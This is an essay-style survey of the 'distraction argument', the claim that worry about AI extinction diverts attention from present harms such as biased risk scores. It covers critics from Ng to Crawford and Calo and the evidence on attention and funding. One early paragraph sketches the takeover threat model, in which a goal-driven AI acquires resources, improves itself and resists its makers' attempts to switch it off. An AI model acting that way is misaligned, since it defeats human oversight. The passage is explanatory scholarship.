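# The distraction argument in AI ethics writing, 2015 to 2022

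## What the argument claims and how it began

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to extinction or takeover by future artificial intelligence (AI) reduces the attention or resources given to harms from AI already in use. These "present harms" to people include discrimination, surveillance and wrongful decisions. The competing worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Computer scientists and philosophers were making the distraction argument in interviews and essays by early 2015, and it became one of the most common criticisms of people who study the long-term dangers of AI.

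### Two new subjects, 2014 and 2015

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the burst of public interest in dangerous future AI mainly to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and to the celebrities who spoke up around it. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning behind the fear in steps. People find it hard to specify what they want from a machine. Whatever goal they give it, the machine will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it can also redesign itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, and it may overtake humans in a short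 time. When its makers notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to switch it off, they face a machine that plans better than they do.

Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk compared building it to "summoning the demon". The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) collected both remarks in *Should we be afraid of AI?*. On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that works on existential risk, announced an open letter from AI researchers, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories asked for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. They included Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, but also Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who soon argued publicly against Bostrom. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign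 Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, complained that the media had "grossly distorted" it into doomsday scenarios.

Within days, Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme on safe AI, according to a 15 January announcement by CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. In July the institute picked 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker (Kumar, 2015).

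A month before the letter, a different group of researchers had met in Montreal for a one-day workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, at the conference now known as NeurIPS. They were worried about software that helps to decide who gets a job, a medical treatment or a visit from the police. The organisers were responding to a White House report on big data, which had warned that such decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. Their questions included how to remove discriminatory biases from a classifier (a program that sorts people or things into categories) while keeping it accurate, and how to test classifiers already in use. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had left her job in 2011 to study these problems, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014) that she was "super excited that this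 workshop happened at all". This and similar workshops led to a dedicated conference, the FAT* Conference, held in New York in February 2018.

### A claim about cause and effect

People who make the distraction argument hold that present harms would get more attention, money or political effort if people worried less about machine takeover. This requires that something be scarce, such as newspaper space, grants or officials' time, and that both concerns draw on the same supply of it. A critic who goes on to advise people to worry less about takeover must also hold that the loss of attention and resources for present harms outweighs whatever the worry achieves.

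*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of existential risk talk on individual people's concern from its effect on institutions. A critic could be right that such talk distracts legislators but wrong that it distracts newspaper readers. Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstructed the argument from opinion pieces and interviews, list four ways the talk might divert attention. It might raise hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, help companies turn public debate towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws for machines that do not exist yet. Their reconstruction also includes the premise that these effects, if they occur, pull effort away from present harms. They drew the list mostly from writing of 2023 and 2024, and the critics of 2015 were much vaguer about how the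 diversion would happen.

Critics often make other claims alongside the distraction argument. Some say that superintelligence is impossible or very unlikely, some that it is too early to work on it, and some that present harms matter more. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections to concern about AI risk, has separate entries for the view that superintelligence is too far off to spend resources on and the view that today's problems, such as algorithmic bias, should come first. Neither entry is about how worrying about superintelligence affects people's attention.

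An invented case shows why the difference matters. Suppose a university group has a million dollars a year to check courtroom software for racial bias. A rich donor gives ten million to a laboratory that studies how to control superintelligent machines, money he would otherwise have put into rockets, and the press goes on reporting the group's findings as before. If superintelligence is impossible, the donor has wasted his money. If it is possible but three hundred years away, the laboratory opened far too soon. If biased sentencing is by far the more serious problem, the donor chose badly. In all three cases the university group has lost nothing, because it would not have received his money anyway and its press coverage has not changed.

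The distraction argument would be true if worry about superintelligence had taken money or attention away from AI auditors. For example, a donor might have been about to fund the auditors when he read Bostrom and changed his mind, or an editor might have dropped their findings to make room for a story about killer robots. The auditors would then have lost out even if superintelligence were ten years off and deadly. Whether superintelligence is coming and whether worrying about it takes money or attention from other work are separate questions.

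The donor's money could have gone to the auditors, but what money could have bought is often very different from what it would have bought. The first is a matter of opportunity cost, which is what is given up when time, money or attention goes to one thing and not another. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in those terms in 2017. Baum remarks that people who rank problems by their effect on the very long run see long-term AI as competing with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly compare it with near-term AI. If such people gave up on long-term AI, most of them would presumably turn to those other catastrophes and not to courtroom software.

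### The early statements, 2015 to 2017

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, is the source of the argument's most quoted line. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The interview had appeared by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) reposted it on the robotics site Robohub. In his own written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that nobody had even landed on Mars.

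Ng's Mars comparison amounts only to the claim that it is too early. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported, he told a conference that he did not object to "people starting committees to study this" but did not want to sit on one. It would be odd to say that about work he considered a harmful diversion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, read the comparison as a preference for well-understood problems over speculative ones. They put the complaint about distraction in the same category, which conflates two objections, because a problem can be speculative without taking anything away from other work.

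The usual reply to "too early" is that a distant danger may need early work. When Etzioni argued in 2016, from a survey of experts, that superintelligence was not coming soon, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case did not depend on its coming soon. Ng's version is harder to answer than Etzioni's because Ng said both that the problem was far away and that he did not know how to work on it productively. The only good answer to the second point is to show him some productive work. The 37 grants of July 2015 were awarded in the hope that such work could be done.

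But Ng also made the distraction argument that month. In an interview published on 2 February 2015, *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), he pointed to the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States whose jobs automation might affect. He said government and business leaders needed to have "a serious conversation" about that, and called the hype about killer robots "an unnecessary distraction". This contains the whole argument, in which leaders have limited attention, one topic uses it up, and another gets too little. He offered no evidence that leaders were neglecting truck drivers because of the hype. Stanford GSB (2017) later reported his view that the hype served to "whitewash" job losses, which is a stronger charge because it implies that someone was using the hype to cover them up.

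Floridi used the same word in the spring of 2015 in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, an article for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. He called the belief in a coming superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting" and "a rich-world preoccupation". Most of the problems he thought people were forgetting, such as environmental disasters, financial crises, terrorism and famine, had little to do with computers. His charge was therefore wider than the distraction argument, and harder to believe, because it is not obvious that interest in superintelligence drew anyone away from work on famine. He came closer to the distraction argument in May 2016, in the essay that quoted Hawking and Musk, when he told readers to stop worrying about "sci-fi scenarios" and turn to "AI's actual challenges". His example was Tay, a chatbot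 that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter after 16 hours because it had picked up Nazi slogans from users.

Floridi also thought superintelligence "utterly implausible", which may explain why the claims are so easily confused. Someone who is sure that a danger is imaginary will see any time spent on it as time taken from real problems. People who took the danger seriously also complained of distraction. When the grants were announced, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. In his version, the film's robots drew attention away from safety research.

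Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a different claim. In UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The line also appears in his book *The Master Algorithm*, and Grunberg's *Smart* reproduces the full sentence, which begins with people's worry that computers will get too smart. Domingos was saying that people had picked the wrong problem, but he did not say that worrying about it made them pay less attention to the real one.

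Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made the distraction argument in *The New York Times* in June 2016. That October, Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, gave a talk in Zagreb called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He spent most of it arguing that the danger from superintelligence is unlikely. He reduced Bostrom's case to six premises, from "thinking minds exist" to a machine's wish to improve itself, and attacked the weak ones. He argued, for example, that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that current AI improves through huge amounts of data, with no obvious part that a program could rewrite to make itself smarter.

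The distraction argument comes at the end, and Cegłowski was unusually specific about who was distracted. He said that programmers had built a powerful system of social control and that the people running it were "distracted by a crazy idea". He compared them to atomic scientists so absorbed in whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. He also argued that the idea could do damage directly, because people who think more data leads to superintelligence have a reason to collect as much data as possible, and so to spread surveillance. If he was right, belief in superintelligence makes a present harm worse, whether or not it distracts anyone.

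Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, two professors in Gothenburg, argued in a computing magazine in February 2017 that the chance of superintelligence was "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future. They thought that, unlike with climate change or gene editing, AI was too immature for anyone to assess the risk or plan a response. They wrote that the "very real and substantive threat" was automation. They therefore made all three of the neighbouring claims, but not the distraction argument, because they did not say that fear of superintelligence was why governments had no plan for lost jobs.

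Of this group, Don Howard, a philosopher of science at Notre Dame, stated the distraction argument most plainly. He wrote in *Apocalyptomania* that "we are distracted" from "much more important, near-term" problems such as autonomous weapons, predictive policing and surveillance, and that "our intelligence and moral energies" would be better spent there. The post is undated, but it opens with Musk's speech to the 2017 meeting of American state governors, so Howard wrote it at least a year after Crawford's essay. He also suggested that the distraction might arise because, for anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, even the smallest chance of it outweighs every other consideration. Cegłowski had made much the same point about the "astronomical numbers" in Bostrom's book. This explanation applies to people who reason that way, but Howard did not show that many legislators or funders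 did.

Howard supported his scepticism by asserting that no one was trying to build a universal AI. That was wrong when he wrote it, since Baum describes a community of researchers with that aim. The mistake weakens his case that the danger is unlikely but doesn't affect his complaint about distraction.

Ng, Dubhashi and Lappin saw unemployment as the neglected problem, but most of it was still a forecast. Ng's truck drivers still had their jobs, and Dubhashi and Lappin cited an estimate that up to half of all jobs in countries like Sweden and the United States could be lost over the next few decades. They were setting one prediction about AI against another. Ng, Domingos and Floridi said little about discrimination by software already in use, which had brought the researchers to Montreal in 2014, but Crawford made it the centre of her essay.

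## Kate Crawford's 2016 essay and the question of whose risks count

Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* in The New York Times on 26 June 2016. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom about "the singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than humans, had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this "hand-wringing" a "distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She argued that those problems might already be making inequality worse at work, at home and in the courts, because developers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorise people and choose their advertisements.

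The grants of July 2015 show that the money Crawford mentioned was real. But in the opening of her essay, she named only money and conferences that one subject had gained, without identifying any that another subject had lost.

### The cases

Crawford then turned to cases of discrimination. In 2015 Google's image-recognition software labelled an African American couple as gorillas. Boing Boing, a blog that recommended the essay, listed sentencing, hiring, policing and terrorist watchlists among the areas where software was already treating people unfairly.

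The best-documented case came from ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, which a month earlier had reported its tests of a commercial program called COMPAS. The program scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and used public records to find out which of them the police had arrested again within two years. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. They calculated how often the predictions for 7,214 defendants were wrong, and in which direction.

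The program overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of Black people had a higher-risk score, against 23 percent of white people. Among those with a new arrest, 48 percent of white people had a low score, against 28 percent of Black people. After the reporters adjusted for age, sex, and earlier and later crimes, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score.

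Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the scores were fair because a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's own figures, 63 percent of Black defendants with that rating reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no risk score can satisfy both ideas of fairness unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate, so each side could be right by its own measure.

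*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in the data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent, but the mistake had little effect on the error rates. More importantly, ProPublica compared scores with arrests and did not measure what judges did with the scores. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Baum went further than these figures support when he summarised Crawford's example as bias "resulting in harsher prison sentences".

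The ProPublica study also includes a detail that complicates the distraction argument. The reporters spoke to Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk-scoring tools in 2013. She had found no substantial set of American studies on whether such scores were racially biased, and told them, "The data do not exist." Her review covered research from before March 2013, more than a year before Bostrom's book came out. Worry about superintelligence therefore can't have started the neglect of this question, though it may have prolonged it.

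### The argument from social position

Crawford ended her essay by saying that the "loudest voices" on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that "perhaps for them" the biggest threat was "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". She wrote that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here".

Crawford's essay opens by arguing that attention to superintelligence takes attention away from discrimination. It closes with a different argument, that the speakers' wealth, race and sex explain which dangers they notice, and their prominence explains why everyone else hears about those dangers. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if the people warning about superintelligence had been representative of the population, their warnings could still have pushed courtroom software out of the newspapers. And even if newspapers had unlimited space, editors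 might still consult only very wealthy people.

The Vox columnist Dylan Matthews had made a similar argument in 2015, the year before Crawford's essay, after attending a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, he called the movement "very white, very male" and thought its growing interest in AI reflected its members' "class position". He suspected that computer science students had persuaded one another that computer science would save the world. Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist, replied in *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves* that the early adopters of the concern about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers. He had been studying genetics and economics when he began to worry.

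Even if Matthews had been right about the computer scientists, they could have been right about AI. People's circumstances may explain why they hold a fear, but they are a poor guide to whether the fear is justified. In January 2017 MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a reply to Cegłowski in which Matthew Gray made a careful version of this objection. Gray accepted that it is reasonable to be suspicious of an idea whose supporters look like cranks, but wrote that once he had heard their arguments, he no longer needed to put much weight on how they had looked at first. Matthews later moved partly towards this position, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that "whiffing it in 2015" had taught him to take the group's wild-seeming predictions much more seriously.

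Social position is also a weak explanation of what people believe. In an October 2017 essay for Boston Review, Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who had welcomed the Montreal workshop, sorted people who think about the future of technology into four groups. As e-flux Conversations summarised it, the optimists tended to be rich, white and male, while the sceptics and pessimists tended to come from marginalised groups. In Crawford's essay, rich white men were the frightened ones. Both descriptions can be accurate, since O'Neil had a separate, mostly male group for people who expect a singularity and worry about it. But if wealth is associated with confidence in one essay and dread in the other, it does not explain why a particular rich man feels either.

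Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, complained more bluntly about O'Neil in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). He said her essay made sense only if opinions about the future were a way of sending "the right class signals". In his view, she had sorted people by type without arguing about whether they were correct.

Crawford's defenders can answer that her argument concerns which questions people ask, even if every answer is true. ProPublica's exchange with Northpointe illustrates this. In its response, ProPublica pointed out that the customers for COMPAS were mainly judges. A judge wants to know how many people with a high score will reoffend, and by that measure the program did about equally well for both races. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, and that chance was almost twice as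 high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Someone who had thought about the program only from a judge's position might never have asked the defendant's question.

This answer works, but it makes the argument more modest. If the problem is that some questions go unasked, the remedy is to include people who will ask them, and that does not settle how much anyone should worry about superintelligence. To argue that people should worry about it less, a critic has to show that there is not enough attention for both superintelligence and the neglected questions. That is the distraction argument again, and it still needs evidence. In the ProPublica case, reporters asked the defendant's question, so a person need not be in the defendant's position to ask it.

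Baum raised another objection to Crawford's account of motives. He argued that if all human lives have equal value, then future lives arguably count too, and there could be far more of those than there are people alive now. Racial bias in today's courts may do little to change those future lives, so people who reason this way give it little weight. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias "also motivates the ignoring of racial bias". On his account, a wealthy philosopher who worries about superintelligence may be thinking about people who will live centuries from now and not, as Crawford suggested, about himself.

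Baum's explanation is the better one for people like Bostrom, who worry about dangers that may arrive long after they are dead. It may fit the celebrities less well. The shared principle is also looser than Baum suggested. Many people object to biased risk scores because a court should not treat two people differently when neither has done anything to deserve it. That objection concerns how to treat a person who is before the court now, and one can accept it without counting future lives. Still, future people have no voice in debates about AI, so anyone who thinks that the unheard deserve more attention has to explain why that does not include them.

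### From attention to method

In October 2016 Crawford returned to the subject in a comment in Nature, written with Calo a year before his own article on opportunity cost. According to the comment's summary, fears about future AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Crawford and Calo (2016) had helped organise four White House workshops on AI that year, and came away thinking that the field had a blind spot. Hospitals and courts were already using AI, yet there were "no agreed methods" for assessing its lasting effects on the people concerned.

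Crawford and Calo left out Crawford's earlier point about affluent white men and broadened the criticism to hypothetical situations of all kinds, which they said had dominated public debate. These included the machine that rules or destroys humanity and the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle from 1967 in which someone must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. Commentators had applied the puzzle to self-driving cars that might have to choose whom to hit. Crawford and Calo objected that it gives little help with larger questions, such as whether to spend the money on public transport instead, or how safe a car should be before it goes on the road. They did not count articles or grants to show that thought experiments dominated, and they called thought experiments "valuable" but insufficient. They said the same of two other approaches, following legal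 rules and industry practice, and designing products around the values of likely users.

As an alternative, Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which examines the possible effects of an AI system on everyone it touches, at every stage from conception to regulation. Their clearest example came from a 2015 study of a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it told doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had "required further care", and the program learned from those records to treat asthma as low risk. An engineer who tested the program on more records from the same hospital would probably have found the same pattern and passed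 it as accurate. To understand the error, someone had to know how the hospital treated patients with asthma. Crawford and Calo wanted analysts to examine hospital guidelines like this one, and the insurance policies that shape patient records.

Crawford and Calo also used the method to identify questions that go unasked. Chicago police were using an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. Crawford and Calo cited a study that found the algorithm made those people more likely to become police targets without reducing crime. They suggested asking whether the police used similar techniques to identify officers likely to commit misconduct. They also noted that wealthy investors could demand an explanation of financial decisions made on their behalf, while poor loan applicants often never learned why a lender had turned them down.

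One remark in the comment weakens its claim about distraction. Crawford and Calo complained that even the many researchers who reject the idea of a singularity support putting "relatively untested" AI into social institutions. Those researchers were presumably not very worried about superintelligence. If they still neglected the effects of deployed systems, the neglect must have had another cause, such as enthusiasm for the technology or a lack of training in social science, and persuading people to stop thinking about superintelligence would not have corrected it.

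### Where the fear came from

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technologists' social position explains what they fear about AI. He started from Musk's story about a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but technologists take it seriously because they already know technology companies, which grow exponentially, crush their rivals and ignore the consequences. He wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

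Chiang thought the fear was probably not a deliberate trick to divert attention from what the companies were doing with people's data. If it were, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook ought to be giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "actually pretty complacent about AI". Zuckerberg is also a counterexample to any simple link between wealth and fear of an AI apex predator. Chiang suggested that attention might drift for a more innocent reason: designing a friendly superintelligence is "simply more fun to think about" than regulating an industry, much as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than dealing with global warming. His main concern was the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

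Alexander replied in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He said Chiang had the history wrong, because the worry came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. Philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Hawking endorsed it before technology billionaires did. Alexander then compared Chiang's reasoning to an imaginary essay about Hollywood. Many celebrities there speak out about global warming, and some people there had behaved very badly, but nobody would conclude that Hollywood was the real problem and the climate was fine.

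The comparison is fair to the part of Chiang's essay in which he inferred that the threat was not real. He also argued this separately, on the grounds that superintelligence is so vague a notion that it might as well be a benevolent genie, but the likeness between AI and corporations adds nothing to that argument. The history damages Chiang's essay less than Alexander thought. Chiang had asked why a surprising number of technologists believed in the danger, and the culture of Silicon Valley could explain why an idea from Oxford caught on there. The correction also does little harm to Crawford's argument, since she wrote about the loudest voices, not the earliest, and Bostrom was one of the two people she named.

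In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave, who worked at a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, offered a historical explanation for the pattern Crawford had described, tracing how intelligence had been used to justify power. Aristotle held that people with more reason should rule and that people without it were slaves by nature. European colonists revived the argument to justify conquest. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", believed that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and American eugenicists later used intelligence tests to decide who was fit to have children. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races and later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

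Cave argued that people who have absorbed the idea that the clever rule the less clever will naturally expect clever machines to rule them. He quoted Crawford's line about affluent white men and added a reason for it. This group has justified its privileges by claiming superior intelligence, so it has the most to lose when something more intelligent comes along. Its members must either hand over their position to the machines or give up the belief that supports it. People outside the group may be less worried, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

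Cave also applied the idea to jobs, the early critics' main concern. Writers on automation often ask what will happen to lawyers and journalists, but Cave cited research suggesting that already marginalised people would probably suffer more from AI. Cave thought the old link between intelligence and the professional class helped to explain this misplaced sympathy for professionals. This claim about misdirected concern does not involve superintelligence.

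He presented these links as lines of enquiry and did not test them. One test would be whether people who believe in a natural hierarchy of intelligence fear AI more than others of the same income and education, for instance. His history also does not affect the argument that AI is dangerous. Aristotle claimed that the clever have a *right* to rule, while Bostrom argues that a machine that plans better than people might be *able* to take control, whether or not it had a right to. Rejecting everything Galton believed would not settle whether Bostrom is correct.

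## The opportunity-cost argument and the evidence on its premises

The most careful early statement of the distraction argument takes up about five pages at the end of Calo's law review article *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). Calo introduces newcomers to questions such as discrimination, the use of force, privacy and lost jobs, then addresses readers who might think these questions trivial if AI is going to end the human world anyway.

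Calo did not think AI threatened humanity's existence in "anything like the foreseeable future". But he accepted that if there was any risk at all, "some thought and debate is worthwhile", and he called it a difficult question how much attention a remote but terrible threat should get. What he objected to was "disproportionate" attention, which could distract policymakers from more immediate harms and discourage investment in research on AI's present effects on society. He considered this opportunity cost the strongest argument against dwelling on the murderous computers of films. The argument needs three premises:

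1. Attention and money for AI's effects on society are limited.
2. The attention and money that go to existential risk would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. Existential risk is too remote to justify that loss.

Every use of money has an opportunity cost, including an audit of courtroom software, so the existence of a cost does not show which work to cut. Calo's use of "disproportionate" already depends on the danger being remote, because judging that a danger gets too much attention requires some idea of how large it is. He offered little evidence that the attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. His footnote cites the Nature comment he had written with Crawford, which had no count of articles or grants either. But he was careful to claim only that attention to an AI apocalypse "has the potential" to distract policymakers.

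### Fixed and growing pools

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) explained why more attention to existential risk could either hurt or help work on present harms. Häggström is a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, the research community that works on keeping advanced AI under control and in line with human aims. The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. If the two compete for a fixed amount of attention and money, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But publicity for safety might also persuade people that AI's effects on society matter in general, and so increase the total. If enough of the increase goes to ethics, it gains too.

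Suppose, using invented figures, that all work on AI's effects on society gets 100 units of money a year, with 10 going to safety and 90 to present harms. Safety then becomes fashionable, and its funding rises to 30 units. If the total stays at 100, only 70 units remain for present harms. If the publicity attracts new donors and the total reaches 140, present harms get 110. If the total reaches 120, they get 90, as before. Work on present harms therefore loses money only if the total grows by fewer units than safety gains.

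Comparing budgets before and after can still mislead. Suppose that without worry about superintelligence, the release of a popular chatbot would have raised funding for work on present harms from 90 to 125 units. If funding rises only to 110, the worry has cost that work 15 units, even though its budget has grown. A test therefore has to estimate what funding would have been without the worry, which nobody can observe directly.

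### What happened to attention and money

In May 2017, some months before Calo's article, Robert Hart pointed out in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* that critics had made an "(admittedly successful) appeal to intuition" but had offered no evidence of distraction. Hart thought the opposite effect more likely. His example was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which started with $13 million secured largely through the work of CSER, the existential risk centre. This shows that work on one concern can bring in money for the other, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

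The four White House workshops of 2016 offer some evidence about officials' attention. Calo hosted the first, on law and governance, and the second was about using AI for social good. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reported that many speakers, especially at the first workshop, wanted to put short-term concerns before long-term ones. Etzioni opened that workshop by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with the long-term dangers and that current efforts should go to issues like jobs and privacy. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had no obvious reason to play down interest in superintelligence.

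The third workshop, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists a technical meeting the day before, with speakers from the Future of Life Institute and Google Brain. Crawford co-chaired the fourth workshop with Meredith Whittaker of Google. It dealt with the social and economic effects of AI and with decisions for the next five to ten years, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. The White House's conclusions, published that October, recommended research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". MIRI welcomed this passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

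Superintelligence therefore had a place in these discussions but did not dominate them. A critic could say that the Pittsburgh workshop might have displaced another meeting on present harms, but that is a much smaller complaint than Calo's. His own article suggests that the pool of attention was growing. He found no congressional hearings on AI before 2016, when there were two within months of each other, and he wrote that policymakers were "finally paying close attention". Fear of superintelligence may have had little to do with this, since there had also been large practical advances in AI, but it had plainly not kept policymakers from paying attention.

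A larger test came in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two open letters warned of extreme dangers from AI. Grunewald (2023) tracked measures of attention and resources for AI ethics through the rest of that year. According to Häggström, they point "quite clearly" to a substantial net increase. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, report that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. They also note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

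These figures are evidence against a large, immediate loss. A smaller one is still possible, because the release of GPT-4 probably increased interest in every aspect of AI and could have hidden it, as the chatbot does in the invented example. The British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn fits the critics' account better, since it emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues argue that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming and not the loss of local habitats. That explanation is reasonable, but a summit has limited time, and time given to existential risk is not available for other topics.

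Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about present harms might require companies to remove biased and toxic material from AI training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. If a regulator can enforce only one set of rules, it cannot fully satisfy both concerns.

### Testing the effect on individual people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument directly in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five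 about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. On a scale from 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were true of individual readers. The increase in the third study could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

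One result in the second study favored the critics. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After the correction, this difference just missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within what chance could produce. However, the third study had no British participants, so it did not fully repeat the second. Every group in the third study considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely.

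The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias, but weaker evidence about whether newspaper stories on one displace stories on the other. An editor who runs a story about superintelligence may have to drop one about courtroom software, but the existential headlines in the experiment did not replace anything, since the control group read no headlines. The main results also come from ratings, and a person can rate every danger highly, whereas money and officials' time spent on one danger are not available for another. Participants also read five headlines once, which may not have the same effect as years of coverage.

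Hoes told the University of Zurich only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones, which is a more cautious claim than the study's title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Häggström reports that in an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to dealing with AI ethics problems. Both studies measured what individuals think, not what foundations fund or how regulators use their time.

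Legislators can hear warnings of extinction without acting on them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, so the warnings do not seem to have distracted the chamber much.

There is also reason to doubt that talk of extinction enlarges the pool of public concern by much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If talk of extinction moves few people, it probably takes little public concern away from present harms and brings them few new supporters.

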